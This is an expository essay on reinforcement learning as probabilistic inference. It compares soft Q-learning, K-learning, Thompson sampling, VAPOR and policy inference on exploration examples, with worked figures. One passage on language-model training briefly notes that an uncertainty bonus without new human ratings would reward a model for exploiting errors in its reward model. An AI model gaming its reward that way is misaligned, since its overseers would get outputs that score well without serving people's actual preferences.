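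*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) derives the general rule that an action's reward plus its later value, minus the soft value of the current state, must equal β times the pointwise mutual information between the action and the event. This mutual information is the log of the ratio of the action's probability given the event to its probability without that information. For the ending worth 4 in the choice version at β = 1, the log-ratio is 2.487, so O is about 12 times as likely when the agent gets the 4 as it is on average.

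Adding a constant to every return leaves the posterior unchanged, so the prior, the posterior and β determine the differences between returns but not their absolute level.

Russo's success conditioning is based on a real event. When a developer keeps only the runs that passed a test, the posterior is an ordinary belief about what happened in a run, given that it passed.

### Uncertainty about the environment

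*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the framework leaves out the inference that matters most in reinforcement learning, which is inference about the environment. An agent usually doesn't know its environment, and its actions determine what it learns. A Bayesian agent would hold beliefs about the environment and consider how each action could improve them.

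The example has N actions, and the agent chooses one in each episode. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. The other actions always give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. Trying action 2 once reveals which reward it always gives.

If more than three episodes remain, the best plan is to try action 2 immediately. If it gives 2, the agent keeps choosing it and loses nothing compared with an agent that knew the answer. If it gives −2, the agent loses 3 once and then always chooses action 1. The average loss, called the regret, is 1.5.

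Soft Q-learning, as they describe it, uses the average reward of action 2, which is 0. With N = 100 and β = 1, it chooses action 2 about once in 270 episodes. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to about once in two million, because the agent then more strongly favours the 99 actions that look better. Raising β makes the choice nearly uniform, but the agent still picks action 2 only about once in 100 episodes. The regret therefore grows at least in proportion to N.

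Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles the problem better. The agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts optimally for it. It therefore tries action 2 half the time until it learns whether the action is good. If the action is good, the agent wastes one episode on average, and if it is bad, the agent loses 3, so the average regret is 2.

### Two repairs

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning, which averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs about each action's value. It values action 2 at

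β · log( ½ · exp(2/β) + ½ · exp(−2/β) ).

The algorithm chooses β from the agent's uncertainty. Each β gives an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and the algorithm uses the β with the lowest estimate. In the paper's example, β is about 0.098, which gives action 2 a value of about 1.93, and the agent chooses that action with probability 0.94. Once the agent knows the reward, β falls to zero and the agent always takes the best action. The average regret is at most 2.2.

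The same exponential average makes exact conditioning overvalue the left door in the chance version, where the environment draws a new ending on every visit and the agent keeps losing reward through its optimism. Here the unknown reward is fixed, so a single attempt corrects any excess optimism. However, K-learning's policy doesn't depend on how many episodes remain, so it would also favour action 2 in a final episode, when the information has no further use.

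In larger problems, K-learning gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) turns the method into a policy-gradient algorithm. The policy maximises an optimistic score with an entropy bonus, while a second update adjusts the temperature to lower that score. An entropy bonus alone encourages random variation at each step but doesn't direct the agent towards what it doesn't know.

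This matters when finding a reward takes a long sequence of deliberate actions. In DeepSea, a standard test, the agent must move right at every step to reach the only reward, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that explores by random variation needs exponentially more episodes as the path gets longer. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' experiments, K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well to longer paths, but soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar whether the agents used tables or neural networks.

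Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, replace the invented optimality variable with a real unknown, which is how the truly optimal policy behaves in an environment the agent doesn't know. They ask how likely that policy is to visit each state and take each action there, given the agent's beliefs about the environment.

The example is a chain of states with a final reward of 1 or −1, which the agent considers equally likely. At each earlier state, the agent can leave with a reward of 0 or move on for a tiny penalty. Leaving at once is optimal if the final reward is −1, and going all the way is optimal if it is 1, so leaving partway is never optimal.

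| Method | Probability of moving on at the first state | Probability at later states | Average episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | Exponential in the chain's length |
| Probability that moving on is optimal, taken separately at each state | 0.5 | 0.5 | Exponential in the chain's length |
| Posterior over the optimal policy's visits | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

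With 20 states, the first two methods need about 524,000 episodes on average. The posterior over visits avoids this because, at any state after the first, it conditions on the optimal policy having reached that state, which implies that the final reward is 1. Thompson sampling also needs two episodes on average, and Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average visit frequencies equal this posterior.

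Computing the posterior is usually infeasible, so VAPOR approximates it by solving a concave optimisation problem with a separate temperature for every state and action. Forcing these temperatures to be equal gives K-learning, apart from small extra entropy terms. For episodes of L steps, VAPOR's regret bound is within a factor of √L of the best possible, ignoring constants and logarithms. VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning on DeepSea. Across 57 Atari games, a simplified version needed about half as much experience as a standard agent to match that agent's peak performance. Adding a fixed entropy bonus to the standard agent reduced this advantage from about twofold to about 1.5-fold.

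In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) keep the optimality variable and add a second yes/no variable for uncertainty. Their agent maximises a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of its uncertainty, with more weight on uncertainty where it knows less. They prove that its regret is close to the best possible over long enough runs.

### A computational tool for known problems

A defender of the equivalence can reply that it was meant as a tool for solving a known or simulated problem, not as a theory of learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues partly agree. They accept that inference and control are closely related when the system is known, and that the probabilities can serve as "dummy variables" in a calculation. They also note that algorithms from the framework perform very well where exploration isn't the main difficulty.

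*Agentic Monte Carlo* uses the equivalence in this way. Its resampling of trajectories works whether or not O is a real event.

The reply is convincing for planning with an accurate simulator, but it doesn't help an agent that must discover how its environment works. Language-model training falls between these cases. The effect of adding a token is known, but people's true preferences are not, and a reward model usually gives only one score per response. A response that could be excellent or terrible can get the same score as one known to be mediocre, and the posterior then treats them alike. A bonus for uncertainty would help if people then rated the uncertain responses. Without new ratings, it would reward the model for exploiting possible errors in its reward.

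### A distribution over whole policies

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* treats the policy itself as the unknown. It gives each deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, a probability proportional to exp(J(π)). J is already an average over the environment's randomness, so lucky outcomes raise a risky policy's probability only through their contribution to that average. In the chance version, going left has an expected return of 0.4 and the other policy has 1, so the probability of going left is 0.354, compared with 0.701 when conditioning on O at β = 1.

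For any single decision, this distribution is the same as the optimum with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The two can differ when the agent returns to the same state. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward, then returns the agent to the start with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the episode.

A deterministic policy that waits will wait on every visit, so its return is 0. The policy that takes the reward has a return of 1. The probability of taking the reward is therefore e/(1 + e), or 0.73, however often waiting leads back to the start.

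An entropy-regularised policy makes a new choice on each visit. Its soft value V at the start satisfies V = log(exp(V/2) + e), which gives V = 1.60 and a probability of 0.55 for taking the reward. Waiting is more attractive here because the agent may get another chance to take the reward and because each further choice earns an entropy bonus. A KL penalty with a uniform prior removes this bonus and gives a probability of 0.65. The remaining gap of 0.08 comes from committing to one action instead of choosing again.

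Random transitions can make the methods give different results even if no state recurs. Suppose the agent has to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 in only half of all episodes, whatever it does beforehand. Choosing the reward of 1 adds only 0.5 to a policy's expected return, so the distribution over policies gives that choice a probability of 0.62. The KL-regularised optimum gives it a probability of 0.73, because both the reward and the penalty count only when the choice arises.

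The paper's sampling algorithm has to keep luck from influencing the comparison, so it makes simulated runs share the same chance outcomes when they take the same action on the same visit to a state. In a slippery grid with a swamp next to the goal, this led the agent to move mostly away from the swamp, whereas with independent outcomes it often moved towards it.

The paper interprets the distribution as uncertainty about preferences, where larger differences in reward express stronger preferences. This interpretation assumes the environment is known, so it doesn't answer the objection about exploration. The distribution also doesn't give the probability that each policy has the highest return. In the waiting example, taking the reward is certainly better, yet the policy that waits has a probability of 0.27.

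### What depends on the Bayesian reading

The improvement guarantee, the gain formula and the convergence of repeated updates are results about optimisation. Their proofs compare scores and never use O. The same is true of the limits on how much harm a policy can do within a given KL divergence.

Sequential Monte Carlo and the other sampling methods use Bayes' rule as arithmetic, so they work whether or not the weights describe real evidence. The same is true of expectation-maximisation with exact conditioning, although making O more probable is useful only if O represents something the developer wants.

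Direct preference optimisation uses statistical inference to infer the reward from real data, namely people's choices between responses. The posterior formula only translates that reward into a policy.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that a full distribution over translations shows how uncertain the model is, a claim that does need the Bayesian reading. If one translation scores 0.1 higher than another and the prior favours neither, the posterior gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 52% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.1, although the evidence about the translations is the same in both cases. These percentages would measure confidence only if the reward divided by β were the log-likelihood of observed data.
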